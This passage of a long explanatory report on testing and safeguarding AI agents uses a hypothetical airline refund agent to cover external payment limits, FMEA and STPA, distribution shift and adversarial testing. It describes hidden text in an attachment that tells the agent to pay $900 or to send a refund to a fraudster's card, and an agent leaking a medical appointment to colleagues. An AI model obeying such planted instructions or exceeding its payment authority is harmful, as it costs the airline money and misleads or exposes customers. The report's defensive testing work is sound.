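The causes need different remedies, but one control can stop all three overpayments. The airline could put a small program between the agent and the payments tool, out of the agent's reach, that allows a refund only if

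$$a \le E - S$$

where $a$ is the proposed refund, $E$ is the most that current policy allows for the booking, and $S$ is the total already sent or awaiting confirmation. Under the new fare rule $E$ is $200, so the program blocks a refund of $400. After the timeout, $E$ and $S$ are both $400, which leaves nothing to pay. The hidden text asks for $900 when $E$ is $400. The program does not have to work out the correct refund, which may depend on details in the customer's letter. It needs only an upper limit.

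Doshi and colleagues favour rules of this kind, enforced outside the agent, because the same harm can come from a model's mistake or from an attack. They built a formal model of a calendar agent and used software to search every sequence of actions up to a certain length. Without the rules, the search quickly found private data leaking into an outside email. With them, it found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They tested only the design and had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules.

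The airline's program would also miss some failures. If it reads the same outdated policy as the agent, it will approve the old refund. Unless it checks the destination, it will approve a $400 refund that hidden text has redirected to a fraudster's card. It also doesn't protect customers whom the agent underpays.

### Why multiplied scores mislead

Teams commonly rank the rows of an FMEA by a risk priority number, which they calculate by rating severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the ratings. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, calls the result "nonsense" because the ratings are ordinal, meaning they only give an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

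In Wheeler's example, which uses the car industry's criteria, two different faults both score 360. One is hazardous, occurs without warning and affects about one vehicle in three, but engineers have a moderately high chance of catching it before production. The other spoils the car's fit and finish equally often, and engineers cannot catch it in the design phase.

The airline's ranking could change in a similar way. Suppose the team rates the hidden text 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 8 for detection, and the wrong fare rule 4, 8 and 5. Multiplying the ratings gives 144 for the hidden text and 160 for the fare rule, so the fare rule ranks first. But the team could just as well have labelled its two worst severity classes 20 and 30 instead of 9 and 10. Although the order of the classes would be the same, the hidden text would then score 320 and rank first.

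Wheeler suggests writing the ratings side by side, with severity first, so that the hidden text becomes 928 and the fare rule 485. A reader of the column objected that 811 would outrank 799, a slightly less severe fault that is far more common and harder to detect. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a vendor's guide, a newer car-industry handbook has replaced the product of the ratings with a table that sets a priority for each combination. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, also rank failures without converting qualitative ratings into numbers.

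Multiplying frequency by severity is legitimate when both are real quantities. Twenty double refunds a month at $400 each cost the airline $8,000. Pan and colleagues estimate risk this way, as the probability of a violation times its average severity, but they warn that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. An average of $8,000 a month could also describe a single loss of $960,000 in ten years, which the airline might find harder to survive.

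### When no part has broken

The FMEA above has no row for the following case, in which every part does what its designers intended. A customer asks for a refund on a flexible ticket. The agent calculates the right amount, the payments tool sends it, and the customer then takes the flight anyway. The seat was still booked because the agent can look up bookings but cannot change them, and nobody else cancelled it.

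The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) collects real cases of this kind. On a ferry service in Washington State, anti-theft devices disabled rental cars because they detected movement while the engines were off. The service stopped until tow trucks had removed the cars. The handbook's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for inadequate control of the whole system instead of starting from broken parts.

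Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, divides the method into four steps. Engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent, which can include money and customer satisfaction as well as injuries, and with the hazards that could lead to them. For the airline, one hazard is that a customer has both the refund and a valid ticket. Engineers then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. Next they look for unsafe control actions, of which there are four types:

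- Not acting: the agent sends no refund when the airline has cancelled the flight and owes the fare.
- Acting: the agent sends a refund when an earlier one for the same booking is awaiting confirmation.
- Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order: the agent sends a refund before anyone has cancelled the ticket.
- Stopping too soon or continuing too long: a fraud hold stays in place after staff have cleared the customer. This type applies only to actions with a duration, so a single payment cannot fall under it.

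Engineers turn each unsafe action into a constraint that forbids it. For example, the agent must not send a refund until someone has cancelled the ticket. The airline could add that condition to the program that checks refund amounts.

In the last step, engineers ask how the unsafe action could happen. Perhaps the customer wrote "I've cancelled", and the agent took this as fact. Engineers also ask why a proper command might not take effect. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which software assumes that its earlier commands worked, especially when it gets no feedback. The double refund also involves missing feedback, but it comes from the opposite assumption, that a payment failed.

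An AI agent can fail even when its tools work and nobody attacks it. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, an agent with working calendar and email tools moves a work meeting and tells the user's colleagues about the medical appointment that caused the conflict.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so this claim deserves some caution. The contrast with FMEA is also smaller for AI systems, because Pan and colleagues extend FMEA to interfaces, memory and the agent's behavior. STPA considers worst cases and gives no failure rates, so the airline still has to count failures to estimate them. It would be sensible to use STPA early, when adding a tool or a constraint is easy, and FMEA for the faults of each component.

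The car industry standard ISO 21448 addresses a closely related problem, the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes the standard as covering sensor limitations and "unknown unsafe scenarios". The codeshare error is similar because the model works as built but was never good enough for those tickets.

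Drawing on the standard, Pan and colleagues warn that failure counts can miss dangerous behavior. California's self-driving test records count disengagements, in which a vehicle leaves autonomous mode, so they omit dangerous driving when nobody takes over. The airline would make the same mistake if it counted only the refunds that staff overruled. It should also check a random sample of payments that nobody questioned.

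### Four levels of diagnosis

After a failure, the airline has to work out where to look for the cause. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels.

| Level | What fails | Refund agent's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data, its retrieval or the software that runs it | The agent retrieves the old fare policy |
| 2. Operational loop | The agent's cycle of checking, acting and stopping | It retries a payment without looking up whether the first one went through |
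| 3. Agentic conduct | The action breaks a limit on authority, honesty, privacy or safety | It sends $900 that no policy allows |
| 4. Network and governance | The arrangements among several agents, or the oversight around them | The fares team changes a policy, and nobody has the job of telling the agent's engineers |

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. In a loop failure, the agent breaks its rules for checking and stopping, while in a conduct failure, it takes actions it was not authorized to take. Severe incidents often involve several levels. In the hidden-text example, the model obeys an instruction it should have ignored, the loop skips a check and the payment exceeds the agent's authority, perhaps because nobody was responsible for testing hostile attachments. Retraining the model would address only part of this. Pan and colleagues advise engineers to specify an agent's work as carefully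 as a junior operator's and to restrict its permissions as if it were an untrusted account.

### Tighter targets as review is removed

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but it is unacceptable when it runs unsupervised.

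The airline can put numbers on this. Let $T$ be the highest rate of wrong payments it will accept, $r$ the share of refunds that a clerk reviews, chosen at random, and $c$ the share of wrong ones that the clerk catches. The agent's own error rate $e$ must then satisfy

$$e \le \frac{T}{1 - rc}$$

The airline's limit is one wrong payment in 10,000. If a clerk reviews every refund and catches 95 percent of the errors, the agent can be wrong once in 500 requests. If the clerk reviews only half the refunds, the agent can be wrong about once in 5,250 requests, and with no review, once in 10,000. Cutting reviews by half therefore removes most of the room for agent errors. The current agent is far from ready for any of these levels of review. If all 139 of its monthly failures were wrong payments, about seven would get past even a clerk who reviewed every refund.

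The clerk may not keep catching 95 percent of errors either. Doshi and colleagues note that people who receive too many requests for confirmation become habituated to them. If the clerk caught only 80 percent, the agent would have to be wrong no more than once in 2,000 requests, even if the clerk reviewed every one. The airline should measure the catch rate by slipping known errors into the clerk's queue.

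Targets should also differ by severity. A target rate is reasonable for marginal errors, but a fixed daily cap on payments would suit the airline better for catastrophic ones, especially because proving a very low rate takes an enormous number of test requests. Pan and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that a person confirms and keeping irreversible actions behind controls until those controls have worked reliably in use. The refund agent could start by drafting refunds, then pay small ones by itself, and leave anything above $500 to a clerk.

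## Testing on data that differs from the training data

The airline's operating envelope includes circumstances that past requests represent poorly, such as new fare rules, so its engineers need tests that deliberately differ from the training data. Which tests they need depends on what changes.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $x$ be an input, such as a refund request, and $y$ the right answer to it. There are two ways to write the probability of meeting a particular pair:

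$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Researchers name the main types of distribution shift after the factor that changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Refund agent's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, the mix of inputs | $P(y \mid x)$ | Codeshare tickets rise from 1 to 20 percent of requests, but the right refund for each request is the same as before |
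| Label shift | $P(y)$, the mix of right answers | $P(x \mid y)$ | Fraudulent claims fall from 10 to 1 percent of the total, but look the same as before |
| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$, the right answer to a given input | Often $P(x)$ | The airline halves the refund on one type of ticket, so a request that used to merit $400 now merits $200 |

Covariate shift would not harm a model that had learned the right rule for every kind of request. It harms the refund agent because the agent handles codeshare tickets badly. Under concept shift, even a previously accurate agent will get every affected request wrong if it keeps applying the old rule. Real changes often combine the types of shift. A new gang of fraudsters, for example, would raise the share of fraudulent claims and probably also change what those claims look like.

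### A fraud flag that gets worse without changing

Suppose the agent flags 90 percent of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95 percent of honest claims alone (its specificity). If a share $\pi$ of claims is fraudulent, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi + 0.05\,(1 - \pi)}$$

For the airline's 10,000 monthly requests, this works out as follows.

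| | 10 percent fraudulent | 1 percent fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Honest claims flagged | 450 of 9,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Alarms that are right | 67 percent | 15 percent |
| All claims sorted correctly | 94.5 percent | 95.0 percent |

The model has not changed, and its overall accuracy has risen slightly. But staff used to find fraud in two out of three flagged claims and now find it in fewer than one in six, so they may start approving flagged claims without checking them carefully.

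A supplier could make the same flag look even better by testing it on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, because 95 percent of its alarms would then be correct. The airline should therefore ask for the flag's sensitivity and specificity and put its own fraud rate into the formula. The result is still approximate, because sensitivity and specificity can change when fraudsters change their methods.

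### Shortcuts and underspecification

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The refund agent could learn a similar shortcut if most of the forged receipts in its training data came from one PDF editor. It might then flag that editor's files and miss a forged photograph. A test on randomly chosen past claims would not reveal this, because most of the forgeries in it would come from the same editor.

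The ink did carry information about the diagnosis, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse on the usual test. D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with underspecification, in which the data contain too little information to choose between models. A training procedure can then produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

A standard epidemic model shows how this happens. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. Both pairs of values fit early case counts equally well, but at the peak, 30 percent of the population has the disease with the first pair and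 under 5 percent with the second.

To see whether large models have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. Their accuracy on the usual test averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the usual test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

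The team found similar differences in more practical settings. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in the training data than on the standard test. The team also trained copies of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the test, but the correlation between their judgments about occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

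The airline therefore has to repeat its tests on changed data after every retraining, even if the training data, the code and the usual test score are the same. Its engineers can also use this variation by training several copies and keeping the one that performs best under the changes they expect.

### ImageNetV2, WILDS and the Epic sepsis model

Even a small change in the data can lower accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels under the original instructions. Accuracy on the new set, ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original.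 The best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, a famous older model, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent.

The results of Recht and colleagues suggest that the models scored lower because the new photographs were slightly harder. When the team kept only the easiest candidate photographs, it recovered the original scores almost exactly. Chance could account for only about one point of the difference in a sample of that size. If the cause had been years of tuning models to the old test images, the newest models should have gained least on the new images. Instead, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the models' ranking barely changed.

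*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark for larger changes that arise in practice. It divides ten datasets by hospital, camera, time, user or region. These are five of the results for models with standard training.

| Task | What differs in the changed test | Familiar data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumors in tissue samples | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Detecting toxic comments | The demographic group with the lowest accuracy, compared with the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
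| Predicting star ratings from reviews | New reviewers, scored at the 10th percentile and compared with the average | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing computer code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

The table shows how large a drop can be, but not how common large drops are, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops. They left out datasets in which a real change made little difference to performance, including one on recognizing objects on the road in different places.

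Koh and colleagues also explain that a drop in a model's score on new data can be misleading, because the new data may simply be harder. In the dataset on counting wheat heads, the training images come from Europe and the test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to detect, so a model could do worse in a new region even after training there. To isolate the effect of the shift, they keep the test images fixed and compare the original model with one that has also trained on some images from the new region. The model with mixed training scores 63.3, compared with 49.6 for the original.

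Epic Systems, which supplies hospital software, built the Epic sepsis model to score each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model in 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published a test on 38,455 hospital stays showing that it performed much worse than Epic had reported.

The researchers' main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18 percent of patients and still missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

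The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on that target learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have already recognized. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Because the hospital and the definition changed together, the case is only partial evidence about distribution shift. It is better evidence that buyers should test a model against their own definition of failure.

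### Accuracy on the line

ImageNetV2 lowered every model's accuracy but hardly altered the ranking. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how far this pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many kinds of change, the points lay close to a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

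Here $A$ is accuracy, $m$ and $b$ are the slope and position of the line, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. The line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4 percent on the satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but seldom off it.

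Where this relation holds, a team can choose the best model for the new data by picking the one with the highest accuracy on the familiar data. That model will usually still score lower on the new data than on the familiar data.

The relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data did not hold for tissue samples from a new hospital. Models with 95 percent accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent at the new one. The relation also failed when Miller and colleagues added certain kinds of random noise to images. Models with broad earlier training sometimes showed a different linear relation between the two accuracies than models without it.

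Wrong labels can even reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used images of digits whose colors usually matched the right answer. When some training labels were wrong and the models fitted every label, including the wrong ones, models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on new data. Stopping the training earlier restored the usual relation. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports reversals on real-world data too. The airline could see the same reversal if it trains its agent on clerks' past decisions, since some of those will be wrong.

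These results are compatible with those for the 50 copies of ResNet-50, whose usual scores predicted almost nothing. Those scores were nearly identical, whereas the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues compared ranged from about 20 to 83 percent. Accuracy on familiar data can separate a good model from a poor one and still be useless for choosing between two good ones. An airline with a shortlist of agents that all score about 98 percent is making the second kind of choice.

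### What studies of current models show

Medical models still often lose accuracy when they are moved to a new hospital. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) moved sepsis models between American and Swiss intensive care units, using records of 216,536 stays. The moved models had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.69, while models trained on all the local data reached 0.70 to 0.77. Both were tested on the same patients, so harder cases at the new hospital cannot explain the gap. But models trained on only 5 percent of the local records usually did worse than the moved ones.

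In some cases, a model used at a new site still ranks patients well by their likelihood of illness, but its threshold for diagnosing them is wrong. *NeuroPlast* describes a small chest X-ray model trained on images of children in Guangzhou. On images from Qatar and Bangladesh, its accuracy fell from 97.9 to 79.5 percent. It still detected 99.4 percent of pneumonia cases, with an AUC of 0.949, but it wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in about four out of ten healthy patients. A new threshold might prevent many of these errors. The same study's skin-cancer model had a worse problem, catching 45.2 percent of melanomas in Vienna but only 18.6 percent in Barcelona. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found a pattern closer to the X-ray case. Models lost up to 24 percent of their specificity at outside sites, while their sensitivity mostly stayed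 above 85 percent.

Epic's second sepsis model, which hospitals tune on their own records, is considerably better than its first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But the threshold score at which the new model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

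At the 60 percent setting, between 13 and 26 percent of the new model's alarms were right. Differences in sepsis rates between sites explain only part of this range. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the lowest sepsis rate, but its alarms were right more often than Michigan's because the model wrongly flagged 4 percent of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis, compared with 17 percent of Michigan's. The fraud-flag formula is still correct here, but each site has to measure its own specificity before using it.

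The way evaluators count predictions can affect a model's measured performance as much as the hospital where it is tested. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the new Epic model had an AUC of 0.86 when they counted each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Clinicians see the predictions one at a time, so the higher number may give them too much confidence in any single alert.

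Other models have performed well on data from new sites. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation for Intracranial Hemorrhage* reports an AUC of 0.960 for detecting brain bleeds in scans from an Iraqi hospital that had supplied no training data. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* reports AUCs above 0.95 at one outside site for kidney injury at the time of prediction, but much weaker results for predicting injury 72 hours ahead. Published successes may not be typical, because teams with strong models may be more willing to test them on outside data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8 percent of the studies it covered included such a test.

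*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that large-scale training has generally made language models more robust, but long documents and conversations of several turns remain difficult. In *LANTERN* (2026), models further trained to follow instructions handled altered inputs better than models without that training, and size alone did not guarantee robustness. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites drops in accuracy of more than 25 percent when test questions were changed in ways that did not alter the knowledge they required. Those drops were for older models such as GPT-4 Turbo, but *Brittlebench* (2026) found that the newer Claude Opus 4.5 also lost accuracy when prompts changed.

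Few studies test models on real changes in what people ask. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did so in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI's models. They trained small models on prompts from one period, place or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. Another language model compared their answers with those of models trained on prompts from the new setting and judged which were better. The original models lost 73 percent of these comparisons on average, and 88 percent when the user group changed.

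These percentages show how often an answer was worse, even if only slightly, and should not be read as falls in accuracy. The result is most relevant to an airline that trains a small model on its own customers' letters. It is weaker evidence about a large general-purpose model that works from written instructions, so an airline using one would need to run its own tests.

### Building the tests

Developers usually pick test examples at random from past data, which tends to put closely related examples in both the training and test sets. One cancelled flight may produce 300 nearly identical claims, and an agent trained on 240 of them will find the other 60 easy. The airline should keep related claims in the same set and hold back whole blocks of data for testing, such as the latest three months, one partner airline and one language. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) illustrates the difference between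 the two methods with classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Holding back whole datasets revealed a gap of 8.4 percentage points for one classifier, and none of seven standard remedies closed it.

Splitting the data by one factor gives little assurance about changes in another. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* makes this point about time, place, equipment and population, and adds that developers most often omit the test on new equipment. A split by time also covers only changes that have already happened, so catching later ones requires monitoring after release. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. Testing on records from 2019 could not have revealed this problem. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* cautions that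 some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources.

Engineers should report the result for the worst group alongside the average, because the average alone would hide the agent's trouble with codeshare tickets. But a small group can score badly by chance. Suppose the airline divides its test into 30 groups of 20 requests, and the agent's true accuracy is 95 percent in every group. There is still about a 90 percent chance that at least one group will score 85 percent or less.

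A model can also score well on a small group by luck. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that a search over many settings may select a model that got two minority examples right by chance. The airline should collect more examples from its small groups before drawing conclusions. If it has thousands of groups, it could report a low percentile of the group scores instead of the minimum, as Koh and colleagues do for reviewers.

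Each change that the airline foresees needs its own test, and each test can go wrong in its own way.

| Foreseen change | Test | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A new codeshare partner | Tickets from an existing partner that engineers kept out of training | The new partner may use different fare codes |
| A new fare rule | Past requests, with the right refunds recalculated | With the old answers, an agent that ignores the new rule gets full marks |
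| More blurred receipts | Blurred photographs that customers really sent | Artificial blur may not resemble the real kind |
| Less fraud | Past claims, weighted so that 1 percent are fraudulent | The remaining fraudsters may use new methods |

D'Amour and colleagues also recommend contrastive tests, which change one detail of an input and compare the two outputs. The airline could change only the customer's name, which should not affect the refund, and then only the fare class, which often should affect it. These tests can reveal a shortcut that an average score would hide, but only if someone thinks to change the relevant detail. Testers are more likely to think of a customer's name than of the software that made a PDF.

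The last check is for leakage, which occurs when a test contains information the model will not have in use, or examples it has already seen. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, although an order for antibiotics often means a clinician already suspects an infection. The airline's records might include a note saying "sent to fraud team", which staff add only after a claim has looked suspicious. An agent that reads this note will do very well in the test and much worse on new claims. Engineers should rebuild each test request as it stood when the agent would have had to decide.

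Leakage is harder to rule out when somebody else trained the underlying model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that standard tests on unfamiliar images may be too easy for large models, possibly because their training data included similar images. For the refund agent, the safest test requests are private ones that customers wrote after the model's developer had finished collecting training data. These requests become a less reliable test once engineers use them to choose between versions, because the chosen version may have scored highest partly by luck. The airline could therefore use tickets from one held-back partner to choose a version and tickets from another to measure the score it reports.

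## Testing against inputs designed to cause errors

Testing the refund agent on held-back tickets and blurred receipts shows how it handles changes that nobody designed to fool it. Fraudsters look for inputs that fool it, so testers also have to search for the agent's worst errors.

### Why random changes miss the worst ones

Suppose a simple fraud detector divides a photographed receipt into 1,000 patches and records the brightness of each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies every number by either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and flags the receipt if the total exceeds a threshold. One forged receipt scores 0.5 above the threshold.

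The forger now darkens each patch that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens the others by the same amount, which is too little for a person to notice. Each change lowers the score by 0.001, so the score falls by 1.0 in total and the detector passes the receipt. If the forger had picked the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. A random set of changes would have to move the score 16 times that far to get the receipt through, so a tester could try a million random sets without finding this error.

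In a linear model with $n$ inputs, weights of size $m$ and changes of size $\epsilon$ to each input, the worst change moves the score by $\epsilon m n$ and a random one by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, so the gap widens as inputs are added. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued from the first formula that even a simple model is easy to fool if it has enough inputs. They thought neural networks were close enough to linear for a similar method to work. Their method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's loss, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. One network misclassified 89.4 percent of the handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. A network trained on digits with random changes of the same size still misclassified 86.2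 percent.

The tester generally searches the changes an attacker could make for the one that maximizes the model's loss. For images, the attacker is often allowed to change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The tester repeats the search for every image in the test set and reports the share for which it found an error. This share can be far too low, because finding the true maximum is usually impractical and a poor search makes a weak model look strong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, suggest a simple check. If a model appears to do better against an attacker who can see its parameters than against one who cannot, the search has failed, because the first attacker could have used the second's attack.

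### Random errors as a clue to worst-case ones

Random tests still carry some information about worst cases. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, took images that a model classified correctly and added a random amount to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\mu$ be the share of these noisy copies that the model gets wrong, and $d$ the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is itself normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and an error occurs when it exceeds $d$. It follows that

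$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function.

If a model errs on 1 percent of noisy copies of a small color image when $\sigma$ is 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33. The image is made up of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, away. The model handles 99 out of 100 of these large random changes correctly, but a well-chosen change less than a twentieth of the size causes an error. The distance to the nearest error grows slowly as the error rate in noise falls. Cutting that rate from one in a hundred to one in a million would only double the distance, to 0.48.

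Real boundaries are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors in several image classifiers were roughly as far away as the formula predicted. Individual images can differ considerably from the prediction. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the model would mistake it for a miniature poodle at a distance of 0.25. A search found that error at 0.19, and a search for any wrong label found one at 0.02. The relation also did not hold for a digit classifier trained to resist small changes.

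*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks' outputs bend more in adversarial directions than in random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. The finding weakens the noise formula less, because the formula requires a roughly flat boundary but doesn't depend on how the output behaves between the input and that boundary.

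If the formula is approximately right, accidental and adversarial errors on images often have the same cause. Noise sometimes moves an image into a region that the model gets wrong, and an attacker looks for the smallest change that does the same. One team therefore has good reason to test for both. That team can also quickly spot a bad defence by checking whether it improves accuracy on noisy images, since none of the discredited defences that Ford and colleagues examined did.

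The two kinds of robustness are not interchangeable, though. A model trained against small worst-case changes scored 55 percent on images with severely altered contrast, compared with 86 percent for an ordinary model. The formula is also of little use for text, because nobody can measure the difference between a legitimate letter and one with a hidden instruction in standard deviations.

### What a real attacker can change

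Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues questioned whether tiny changes to images have much to do with security. Well over fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. The team looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example.

Researchers often motivated this kind of testing with the example of a stop sign altered so subtly that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. They propose describing attackers by the limits they actually face.

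| Limit on the attacker | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Possible attack on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to detect the change | None they found compelling | Unlikely to be needed |
| The content must survive | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter | An old receipt, photographed again so that software does not recognize it |
| The input must look normal to a person | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards watch | A forged doctor's letter that a clerk may also read |
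| The input must deliver something | Spam that still contains its advertisement | A letter that still tells the agent to pay |
| None | A stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition | Any file at all, if no person opens attachments |

The fraudster writes the whole page of the attachment, and needs to hide text by making it white only if someone at the airline is going to look. So white text isn't really an exception, even though a person sees nothing wrong with the page.

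The criticism applies to claims about security. Small changes to inputs remain useful for finding out what a model has learned, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are reasons besides security to study them. The airline should spend most of its effort on the forgeries and letters that fraudsters would plausibly send.

### Goal, access and budget

Before attacking the agent, testers should write down their goal, what they can see and how much they can spend. One goal might be to get a refund larger than policy allows, and another might be to see someone else's booking. Each needs its own test, because a defence can stop one and miss the other. A vandal might be satisfied with any error rather than the specific one a fraudster needs.

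*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of attacker. Some know everything about a model, including its parameters, some see its output and the probabilities behind it, and some see only the output. The airline's fraudsters are in the last group. Even so, the paper recommends giving human testers the details of every defence. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know how a system is designed, because designs leak and attackers can work them out.

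The budget should count attempts on the live agent separately from practice elsewhere, because the airline might notice 300 strange letters from one address but would not notice a fraudster who rented the same commercial model, built an imitation of the agent and practised on that.

Testers also need a reliable way to tell whether an attack worked. Nasr and colleagues warn that language models used as graders are easy to fool, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. The airline can run the test on a copy of the agent with a dummy payments tool and read the result from the payment log.

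### Attacks adapted to the defence

Many developers test a defence by running a published list of attacks against it. Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 defences for language models. For most of these defences, the reported success rate of attacks was near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules.

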